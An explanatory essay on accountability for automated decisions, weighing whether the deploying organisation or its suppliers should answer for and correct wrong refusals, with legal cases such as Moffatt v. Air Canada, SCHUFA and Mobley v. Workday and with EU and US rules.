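# Who should own an automated decision and have the power to correct it

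## What it means to own an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or prepares so fully that staff usually just confirm it. Public agencies use such software to grant and refuse benefits, and banks, employers and hospitals use it for loans, job applications and treatment. Most of them buy or rent parts of the system from other firms, and when a decision is wrong, it can be hard to find anyone who both has to answer for it and can correct it. An institution that meets both conditions owns the decision. People disagree about which institution that should be.

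Suppose a hypothetical city benefits agency issues 20,000 refusals a month, and 1,000 of them (5%) are wrong because the applicants were entitled to the money. The agency manages its cases with software from one firm. A second firm supplies a risk score for each applicant, a third supplies a language model that staff use to summarise files and draft letters, and a data broker sells the agency records of people's jobs and addresses. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people. The other four are suppliers.

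One of the 1,000 applicants lost a job last year, but the broker's record still lists the job. The stale record raised the applicant's risk score, and the case software queued the application for refusal. A caseworker confirmed the refusal, and the letter gives undeclared income as the reason. The applicant phones the agency and asks who can change the result. Everyone involved may answer truthfully. The person on the phone can read the file but can't reverse the decision. The caseworker relied on the score. People at the scoring firm say the formula worked as designed on the data they received, and nobody at the broker knows that the agency used the record in a refusal.

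### Accountability and the ideas people confuse with it

Much of the recent writing on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which Mark Bovens (2007) wrote with the European Union in mind. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which could be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

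Bovens considers the last part of the definition essential, because without the possibility of sanctions an actor is only providing information. The definition uses the broader term "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone but still get results. The pressure can also come from another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister to act.

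A tribunal that hears appeals meets this standard, but much of what an agency might offer does not. If the benefits agency publishes its error rate on a website, that is transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability, since it doesn't put the figure before anyone in particular who can question it. A helpline lets the applicant ask questions, but the applicant's judgement of the answers has no effect.

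The definition leaves open whether the actor can fix anything, which matters a good deal for automated decisions. (Bovens does allow that a forum may block or amend the decision itself.) The agency's director could explain the 1,000 wrong refusals to a council committee, accept a reprimand, and go back to a system that nobody at the agency knows how to change. Owning a decision means having the power to correct it as well as the duty to answer for it.

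People also confuse accountability with causation, liability and blame. Causation is the easiest of these to establish, but it does the least to settle who is accountable. The usual test is that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act or omission. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out that passing this test only makes someone one causal factor among many. The broker's stale record, the score and the caseworker's click all pass it, and a purchasing decision from years ago probably does too.

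Liability is about who has to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often treat it as the whole of responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. Under strict liability, a court can order compensation without finding that anybody did anything wrong. If the scoring firm paid the agency damages, the decision to refuse the applicant would still stand.

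On the standard philosophical view, which Trystan Goetze sets out in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, people are responsible for something only if they were in control of what they did and in a position to know what they were doing. When a system automatically refuses someone, there may be nobody who meets either condition, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Goetze argues that the people who build and deploy the system should take responsibility anyway by explaining, apologising and repairing the harm, roughly as parents do when their child breaks something. A benefits agency isn't much like a parent, but it can also have a duty to put something right without being to blame for it. For example, a director who started last week isn't to blame for an out-of-date record, but still has to answer for the refusal it led to.

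Correcting a wrong decision can mean reconsideration or system correction. Reconsideration is deciding one person's case again, with the power to reach a different result. System correction is changing the rule, data, model or process that produced the error, and reopening the other cases it affected. Suppose the agency reconsiders the applicant's case and pays. Another 999 wrong refusals from that month still stand, because an appeal helps only the person who brings it, and next month the same system will produce 1,000 more. Conversely, if the broker corrected its records but nobody reopened the applicant's file, the applicant would still have no money. *Corrective Closure Ownership*, an essay on a personal website, makes a similar distinction based on how hard each thing is to undo. It argues that a regime that produces refusals by the million is not easy to reverse, even though a single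 refusal by algorithm may be.

### Many hands

The applicant's trouble on the phone is older than computers. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to hold the person at the top solely responsible, or to hold everyone responsible collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking what each person did, whether it helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted knowingly and freely.

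Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because it would excuse everyone involved and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse an official who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who buys records from a broker can't foresee that this applicant's record will list an old job, but can foresee that some records will be out of date. But Thompson concedes that after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. A thousand wrong refusals a month might result from a careless contract, a threshold that somebody set a little too low, and some clicking by tired staff.

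Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to monitor how the organisation is built and to change it or recommend changes. If they fail to do so, it is clear who is to blame. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but the people who know it best tend to depend on it. Thompson also admits the irony of responding to a problem caused by too many people by adding more.

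Bovens approaches the same problem from the forum's side and lists four ways of choosing whom to call to account: the organisation as a whole, its highest official, any member at all (which is quick but mostly unfair), or each individual in proportion to what they did. All four assume that everyone involved belongs to one organisation, but the benefits agency's refusal passed through five. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) explains that this is worse than having more people to question, because a risk may arise from the way the parts interact and appear only once the system is in use. A year-old employment record might do no harm in a marketing list, and a score that leans heavily on employment might work well with fresh data. Together they produce wrong refusals that neither supplier's own tests would have shown.

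Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in their work on supply chains, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who does what. *Position is Power* (2025) finds such a horizon in language model supply chains, where each firm can add standing instructions to the model but sees only its own and often doesn't know that the others exist.

Computing brought further complications, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum grouped into four barriers to accountability in her 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. In 2022, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the barriers to examine how machine learning had affected them.

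The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which takes a form peculiar to software. Separate groups write separate modules, the modules depend on other people's modules, and no single person makes all the decisions. Machine learning adds the people who chose the data, the people who trained the model and the people who picked the best of several versions. They often started from a general-purpose model that another company had trained, so the agency's language model supplier may well be passing on somebody else's work.

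Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model always gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an accuracy of 94%. If it reaches 94% in the clinic, its developers can call every missed tumour expected. The benefits agency could likewise excuse its 1,000 wrong refusals a month as part of an expected 5% error rate, although somebody chose to accept that rate and could have chosen a different one.

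The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Once people can blame the computer for an error, they tend to stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet played a part but had no intentions. Institutions can find the confusion convenient. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that an opaque AI system can give cover to a political choice. An agency makes such a choice when it decides how many honest applicants it is willing to turn away to catch one fraud, but the decision can end up looking like a technical setting.

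The last case is ownership without liability, where "ownership" means property in the ordinary sense. Software firms hold strong rights in their products, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some suppliers also refuse independent audits by claiming that the system is a trade secret. A firm can own a scoring formula as property without taking responsibility for any applicant's refusal that results from it.

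Nissenbaum's essay is a philosophical argument, and it didn't measure how often the barriers keep people from being held accountable. The barriers may also be easier to overcome than they seem. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem, and they offer unfair discrimination as a precedent. Many computer scientists worked to correct for discrimination, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or as inherent in the mathematics.

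### Accountability sinks

Even if someone worked out who was responsible for each part of the decision, the applicant might be no better off. The city council may know that the director signed the contract for the risk score, but if complaints about the score go to a mailbox where staff can only close tickets, nothing the applicant writes will affect it.

The economist Dan Davies calls this sort of arrangement an accountability sink. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, he uses the term for systems that delegate decisions to a rule book or a set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. The essential part is that a sink "has to break a link", as quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book. It must prevent the feedback of the person affected from changing how the system operates.

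An incident at Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, shows how little technology this takes. In April 1999, 440 squirrels arrived from Beijing without the proper documents, on their way to a collector in Athens. The Dutch airline KLM was left to deal with them. According to CBS News' *Outrage Despite KLM Apology*, KLM said that a government ministry had ordered it to destroy the animals and that the exporter had repeatedly refused to take them back. Staff put the squirrels, apparently still alive, into a shredder from the poultry industry. A nearby squirrel shelter said afterwards that nobody had asked it to help. KLM apologised for a grave ethical mistake, but Finn (1999) reported in *Airline killed 440 squirrels in `giant shredder'* that it also argued it had simply followed the health regulations for live imports.

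The rule had a sensible purpose, to keep out foreign species and diseases. Somebody at the ministry could presumably have made an exception, but the airline was holding the squirrels, and word that a shelter existed seems never to have reached anybody who could act on it. The only safeguard left was for the airline to disobey. A KLM spokeswoman more or less conceded this when she said, "We should have been civilly disobedient," a remark reprinted in Animal People's *Airport deaths on purpose* (1999). Blame quickly fell on the employee responsible for the killing, who, CBS News reported, had to stay at home pending an investigation.

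Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, thinks that managers create some accountability sinks on purpose, to protect themselves, but that others are a by-product of making decisions on an industrial scale. If so, replacing the managers won't be enough. Somebody has to connect the people affected by a decision to a person who has the power to act on what they say.

### A working test of ownership

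Davies also proposes a fundamental law of accountability, which A Working Library also quotes: you can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that you can change it. This is persuasive as a description, but if it were used to assign duties, the benefits agency could shed its accountability for the risk score by signing a contract that forbids it to change the score. Thompson's view that officials can't plead deliberate or negligent ignorance suggests a better rule. An institution that deliberately or negligently gave away its power to change a decision should still be accountable for it.

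The duty to answer, from Bovens, and the power to change things, from Davies, together suggest five things an institution needs to own an automated decision. This list is a working test rather than an established standard, and no law contains it in this form.

1. It learns of the harm, because complaints, successful appeals and warnings from staff actually arrive there.
2. It can get the evidence, including the records, the score, whatever went into the score, and the history of the case, even when a supplier holds them.
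3. It can change the result for the person affected.
4. It can change the system, or stop it. The power to suspend a system while somebody investigates a fault is called stop authority.
5. It bears a cost if it does nothing, such as a court order, a fine, a damaging public finding or somebody's job.

Many people in the example meet one of these conditions. The person on the phone hears about the harm all day but can't change anything. The broker could correct the record in minutes, but never learns that the error matters. The fifth condition is probably the easiest to forget, and it may be the most important one for a benefits agency, because every wrong refusal saves the agency money until somebody makes it pay.

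*Corrective Closure Ownership* proposes a similar test: whether some office is required, authorised and given the resources to correct a decision, and is answerable for doing so. It also warns that an institution can pass such a test on paper, for example with a director's post that stays vacant or a power to reopen cases that depends on the consent of the people who decided them. An institution can meet the five conditions above on paper too, so it helps to ask when it last did what each condition requires, and for which case.

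Five candidates have a serious claim to own the decision. The deployer, here the benefits agency, chose the system and issues the refusals in its own name. The suppliers built the parts and may be the only ones who know how to alter them. A named official, a person inside the owner who answers for a system or a class of decisions, would at least give the applicant somebody to ask for. A reviewer, who checks individual decisions before or after they take effect, is closest to the case and might be able to change the decision immediately. An outside body, such as a tribunal, an ombudsman or a regulator, had no part in the refusal and so has less reason to defend it.

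## The case for the organisation that uses the system

The benefits agency is the obvious candidate, and most existing law already points to it. It chose the system, it signs the letters, and it alone has the legal power to grant the benefit. The scoring firm couldn't pay the applicant even if all its staff agreed that the refusal was wrong. The agency could correct the refusal the same day without understanding the score, because it only needs to know whether the applicant still has a job, and a call to the former employer would settle that.

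If buying a risk score made the scoring firm answerable for refusals instead of the agency, the agency would have a reason to buy every part of its process that tends to attract complaints, preferably from firms that applicants can't reach. Banks and hospitals would have the same reason. The applicant has no contract with the scoring firm and may never learn its name, so in practice often no one would answer for the refusal.

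Lawyers in common-law countries call a duty of this kind non-delegable. An institution can hire a contractor to do the work, but it remains liable if the contractor is careless. The agency can still sue the scoring firm, or insist on a contract in which the firm agrees to cover the agency's losses, but the applicant doesn't have to wait for the two of them to settle the matter.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

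The best-known example is a dispute over two plane tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline and was told that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt then paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back.

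Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but still refused the refund, so it denied Moffatt a reconsideration even though it was promising a system correction.

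In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, treated the dispute as one about negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". (The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's paraphrase, and the airline may never have put it so baldly.)

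Rivers answered that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Rivers ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in all. (Rivers seems to have made two slips of ten dollars in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. On the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

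This is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, and the chatbot gave advice rather than deciding anything. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it isn't clear from the ruling whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The ruling also doesn't identify who built it. Moffatt never had to find out, which is a large part of why the ruling supports holding the deployer responsible. If an outside firm supplied the chatbot, Air Canada could take the matter up with that firm afterwards.

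### The duty in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. An agency that decides to score its applicants is a controller even if the scoring happens on another firm's computers. Article 5 makes the controller responsible for keeping the data accurate and requires it to be able to demonstrate this. A European version of the benefits agency therefore couldn't treat the applicant's old employment record as purely the broker's problem. When a lender refuses a loan with no human involvement, Article 22 obliges the lender to have a person intervene if the applicant asks, and to let the applicant contest the decision. (For a public agency that automates under a national statute, the statute has to contain suitable safeguards.)

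Under Article 82, a person harmed by a breach can claim the whole of the damage from any organisation that shares responsibility for it, and whichever one pays can then recover the others' shares. This leaves the organisations to sort out the many hands problem among themselves. A controller can escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. Courts have also held that the law can apply to suppliers, in the EU's SCHUFA case and in Mobley v. Workday in the United States, but neither ruling released the deployer.

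The GDPR gives controllers some of the access they need. A firm that handles data only on the controller's instructions is a processor, and its contract has to allow the controller to audit it. The firm that hosts the case software is probably a processor. But a broker that compiles records for its own business is a controller, so the agency has no automatic right to audit the supplier whose record caused the wrong refusal.

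The EU AI Act adds duties aimed specifically at deployers. They apply to high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people for public benefits, credit or jobs. Under Article 26, the deployer has to:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use;
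- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people that it is using the system to make, or help to make, decisions about them.

The duty to suspend is close to what stop authority requires. But Article 26 also contains a limit that is hard to reconcile with the argument for a duty nobody can give away. The deployer has to keep the logs, and make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, only to the extent that it controls them. An agency that leaves its logs with a supplier therefore owes less under those provisions than one that keeps them.

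None of Article 26 applies yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

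According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring product for years without having any duties to its applicants under Article 26, and the supplier has some reason to leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make it more accurate. The GDPR still applies, so the bank has a controller's duties.

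### The duty in American banking and government

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, says that a bank's use of outside firms "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. The bank has to meet the same standard as if it did the work itself.

The regulators also said that when a supplier won't share information, a bank should record what it couldn't find out and work out what risk that creates. The bank can then look for other evidence, add controls of its own, monitor the supplier more closely or consider a different one. The missing information doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility.

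In September 2026 the regulators proposed to replace the 2023 guidance. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). But the new text would drop the lists of things for banks to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers, and examiners would defer more to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The 2023 guidance stays in place until the regulators finish the new version. They have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

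The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, covers the models themselves. It replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators accept that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methods, but hold that the same principles apply. Sound practice includes understanding how the supplier's model works and what data it was developed on, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. A lender can do some of this without the supplier's help. It can check how many borrowers the model rated as safe later defaulted, although it will learn much less about the people it turned away.

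SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators left them out because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that only applies fixed rules. If a bank refused loans with the same tools as the benefits agency, the guidance would cover the risk score but not the language model that summarises applicants' files, even though a bad summary can lead to a refusal as easily as a bad score.

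The bank still has responsibility for the language model. The regulators expect its general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out, and the 2023 rule applies to any supplier. But the bank has less guidance on what to ask for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, the agencies were questioning banks informally but not yet prescribing anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

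Neither document is enforceable in itself. A bank that ignores SR 26-2 won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The bank's responsibility comes from underlying laws, and the guidance describes ways to meet it.

The US government has set similar rules for itself. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers high-impact uses of AI, in which a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, provide human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. These duties fall on the agency whether it built the system or bought it. Agencies had until April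 2026 to comply. They can waive some of the requirements but must now disclose any waiver publicly (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*).

The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It requires agencies' contracts to let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, according to the National Law Review. The memorandum doesn't bind suppliers directly. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that binding them would require changes to the government's procurement regulations, so for now an agency has to negotiate this access in each contract.

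Both memoranda still appear to be in force. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21 as the current guidance and as more flexible than the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. The White House's list of memoranda shows no replacement for either between February and late June 2026. The memoranda apply only to federal agencies, so the city benefits agency could ignore them.

### Answering for a system the deployer cannot see into

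All of these rules can leave a deployer answering for something it can neither inspect nor alter, which is the main objection to making it the owner. Four trade associations for banks and financial technology firms documented this problem in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which drew on a roundtable with banks, technology suppliers and regulators. The paper reports that banks may be unable to get test results or performance data from large suppliers of core banking software, cloud computing or consumer data. Almost all banks depend on a handful of cloud companies and AI developers, and can't credibly threaten to leave them. In some cases a bank would face legal obstacles even in asking to see its supplier's contracts with other suppliers.

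The associations speak for firms that would like lighter supervision, so they have a reason to stress how little banks can do. But some of the problems they describe would affect even the most diligent buyer. A supplier may update an AI model continuously, so that last year's test results no longer apply to the system in use. Modern AI systems can also be so opaque that even a supplier acting in good faith couldn't explain them fully.

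Still, the objection applies to only some of what an owner has to do. The benefits agency can't see inside the risk score, but it can receive complaints, look up whether someone was working, pay the applicant and stop using the score. It can't find out why the score was wrong, or repair it, on its own. So opacity hinders system correction far more than it hinders reconsideration, at least when the decision depends on a fact that someone can check. Loans are harder because whether an applicant will repay is a prediction, and a bank that doesn't understand the score may have no independent way to tell that a particular refusal was a mistake.

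Defenders of the deployer's duty have a reply, which is that the duty gives the deployer a reason to demand access before it buys. An agency that expects to answer for 1,000 wrong refusals a month will want to know how the score works and what happens when the data is out of date. If it signs without asking, it has negligently given away its power to correct the decision, and should still have to answer for it. The time to ask is before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. (Clauses that secure evidence and changes are a subject of their own.)

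The trade associations' own evidence supports this reply. Banks told the roundtable that they point to the 2023 guidance when a supplier resists their questions, and that its detail gives them leverage. Some worried that a vaguer version would reduce that leverage, and one participant cited the omission of generative and agentic AI from the model guidance as an example of a damaging change. Four months later, the regulators proposed to drop the lists on contracts and monitoring. If the banks are right about their leverage, the proposal would give them less help in meeting the same responsibility.

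The reply is much weaker when the buyer has little bargaining power. A small bank or a city agency may get the same standard contract as every other customer, and the supplier loses very little if one small customer leaves. The OCC asked small banks about these difficulties in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). Core service providers supply the software on which a bank keeps its accounts. The law firm Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) reports that the OCC had already heard complaints about limited choice, although several small banks also described good relationships with particular suppliers. Leaving can also be expensive. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) mentions the fees that banks pay to move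 their accounts to another system, and argues that an exit strategy is of little use to a bank that can't leave its supplier.

The trade associations want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that "is not commercially available". This would bring back the problem that the non-transferable duty was meant to prevent. If nobody could blame a bank for what its supplier refuses to disclose, a dominant supplier could relieve all its customers of responsibility by disclosing nothing. The associations also suggest judging banks partly on their "circuit breakers", meaning the controls and contractual rights that let a bank detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. This suggestion is better because a deployer can have those controls and rights even if it doesn't understand the system.

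Whether a strict duty is fair seems to depend mostly on whether the deployer could have done without the product. A bank can't operate without software to keep its accounts, but the benefits agency decided claims before it had a risk score and could do so again, more slowly and perhaps at greater cost. If no firm will sell the agency a score that it can question, the duty rightly makes going without one the sensible choice. Small buyers can also act together. The 2023 guidance already allows banks to investigate suppliers jointly, and a dozen cities could refuse a bad contract more effectively than one city could alone.

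When a deployer can't do without a product, somebody else has to put pressure on the supplier. The bank regulators seem to accept this. On the day they proposed the new guidance, they also issued a statement on supervising certain services that core suppliers provide to small banks (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026). They said these suppliers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

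## The case for the suppliers of the system

The benefits agency can pay the applicant, but only the scoring firm can change the formula behind the risk score, and only the broker can find out how many of its other records list a job that has ended. If an institution should answer for whatever it can change, these firms own part of the decision.

Suppose the scoring firm sells the same score to 40 agencies. If only the agencies have to answer for wrong refusals, each must discover the same fault from the complaints it receives and then persuade the firm to fix it. If the firm has to answer for them, one repair helps applicants at all 40. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which for a fault in the formula is surely the firm. Suppliers may also know things that the people affected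 cannot find out. Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs in the Horizon accounting software while the British Post Office was using the software's figures to prosecute branch managers.

### Control in a supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) give the fullest version of this argument in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They criticise most work on algorithmic accountability for looking at one organisation at a time, although several firms now usually produce an outcome together.

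The case for the suppliers begins with how these firms depend on each other. One company's software sends data to a second company's servers, which return a result that may go on to a third. A customer usually needs a large provider far more than the provider needs the customer. Faults also pass from providers to their customers. If a face recognition service works badly for some groups of people, so will every product built on it. The customers may notice that something is wrong but be unable to tell whose part caused it.

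The chain also keeps changing. Providers update their models, customers add features, and software can send data to different services depending on what it finds. A camera system that detects a face might call a second service to identify the person and a third to raise an alert. It may therefore be clear who took part in a decision only after it is made. The benefits agency's list of suppliers could be out of date by the time the applicant phones, even if it was accurate when the agency signed its contracts.

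In the 1990s a software firm shipped a disk and then had little practical control over what the customer did with it. Now the provider usually runs the software on its own machines and rents out access, so it can alter, restrict or withdraw the product while customers are using it. Many smaller suppliers rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so those three companies are part of a very large number of supply chains.

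Finally, suppliers use contracts to pass legal risk to their customers, as the software licences that Nissenbaum described already did. In Europe, providers tend to describe themselves as mere processors under the GDPR, even though they largely determine how the system works. European courts look at the facts rather than the label, but only when somebody brings a case.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the law should hold each firm accountable for what it controls. A company that only stores files might have nothing to answer for. They also warn that if every duty falls on the deployer, a deployer that can never verify how a model was built may pretend that it can, while the firm that built the model has no obligations. This is a good reply to the claim that a strict duty will make buyers demand access, because some buyers will find it easier to sign a form.

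But Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no concrete scheme, and that holding a single organisation to account may sometimes still be right. They argue from how cloud services work and don't measure how often wrong decisions stood because a supplier had control. In the benefits example, the supplier's control wasn't why this applicant's refusal stood, since the agency could have checked the applicant's job itself. Control over the score does matter for the other 999 wrong refusals and for those made next month.

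### SCHUFA and Mobley v. Workday

Courts have applied existing law to suppliers. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

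Under SCHUFA's interpretation, only the lender had to follow Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions, but the lender didn't know how the score worked. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that this would leave a gap in people's protection. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

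The ruling makes a scoring firm answerable for how lenders use its scores. The firm may fall outside Article 22 if lenders treat the score as one factor among many, but it is covered if they follow the score blindly, even though it has done nothing differently. The judges also didn't say how heavily lenders must rely on a score for the article to apply. And SCHUFA can recalculate a score but can't make anybody lend, so OQ would still need the lender to decide again.

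In the United States, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday and was rejected every time. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often came within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened the file. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, which was practical because there were many employers and he alleged that the same screening tools had caused the rejections.

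US discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The judge found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. On this reasoning, a supplier can be liable because of the work it does for the employer, however the contract describes its role. The judge rejected a different theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises both holdings.

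AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* reports that the court later let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40 whom the platform had rejected since September 2020, so that they could join the age claims. In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed some claims and allowed others. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that claims under California employment law can go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. The law firm FMG Law adds that some disability claims also survived, based on the allegation that the software may rely on signs such as gaps in employment, which can accompany illness.

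No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. The theory also covers only discrimination. If software rejected someone because of an outdated record that had nothing to do with age, race or disability, the person would have no claim of this kind against the supplier or the employer.

### Supplier duties in recent legislation

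Under the EU AI Act, the firm that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market is its "provider", and has most of the duties to test and document it. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system meant for a harmless purpose to a high-risk use. If the benefits agency used a general-purpose language model to assess claims, the agency could acquire a provider's duties.

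Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of this rule because a customer who became responsible in this way couldn't meet duties about how someone else had trained the model, while the original developer would be free of them. The final text partly addresses this criticism. The original provider is still no longer treated as the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access. Even this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use is enough to do that. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give, with an exception for some free and open-source components. These duties have been postponed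 along with the rules for deployers.

Colorado will start sooner, with the main duties of its law SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act, applying from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations and how people should use and review it. They must also announce material updates. Deployers must notify the people affected, let them correct wrong data, and have a human reconsider a bad outcome if they ask. So although the law gives duties to both developers and deployers, the applicant still deals only with the deployer.

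The act also sets out how courts divide fault between developer and deployer when somebody sues over unlawful discrimination under existing law. It protects developers when a deployer uses the system in a way the developer didn't intend. It also voids some indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. Otherwise, a large supplier could avoid bearing its share of the liability by having every small customer agree to pay whatever a court ordered the supplier to pay.

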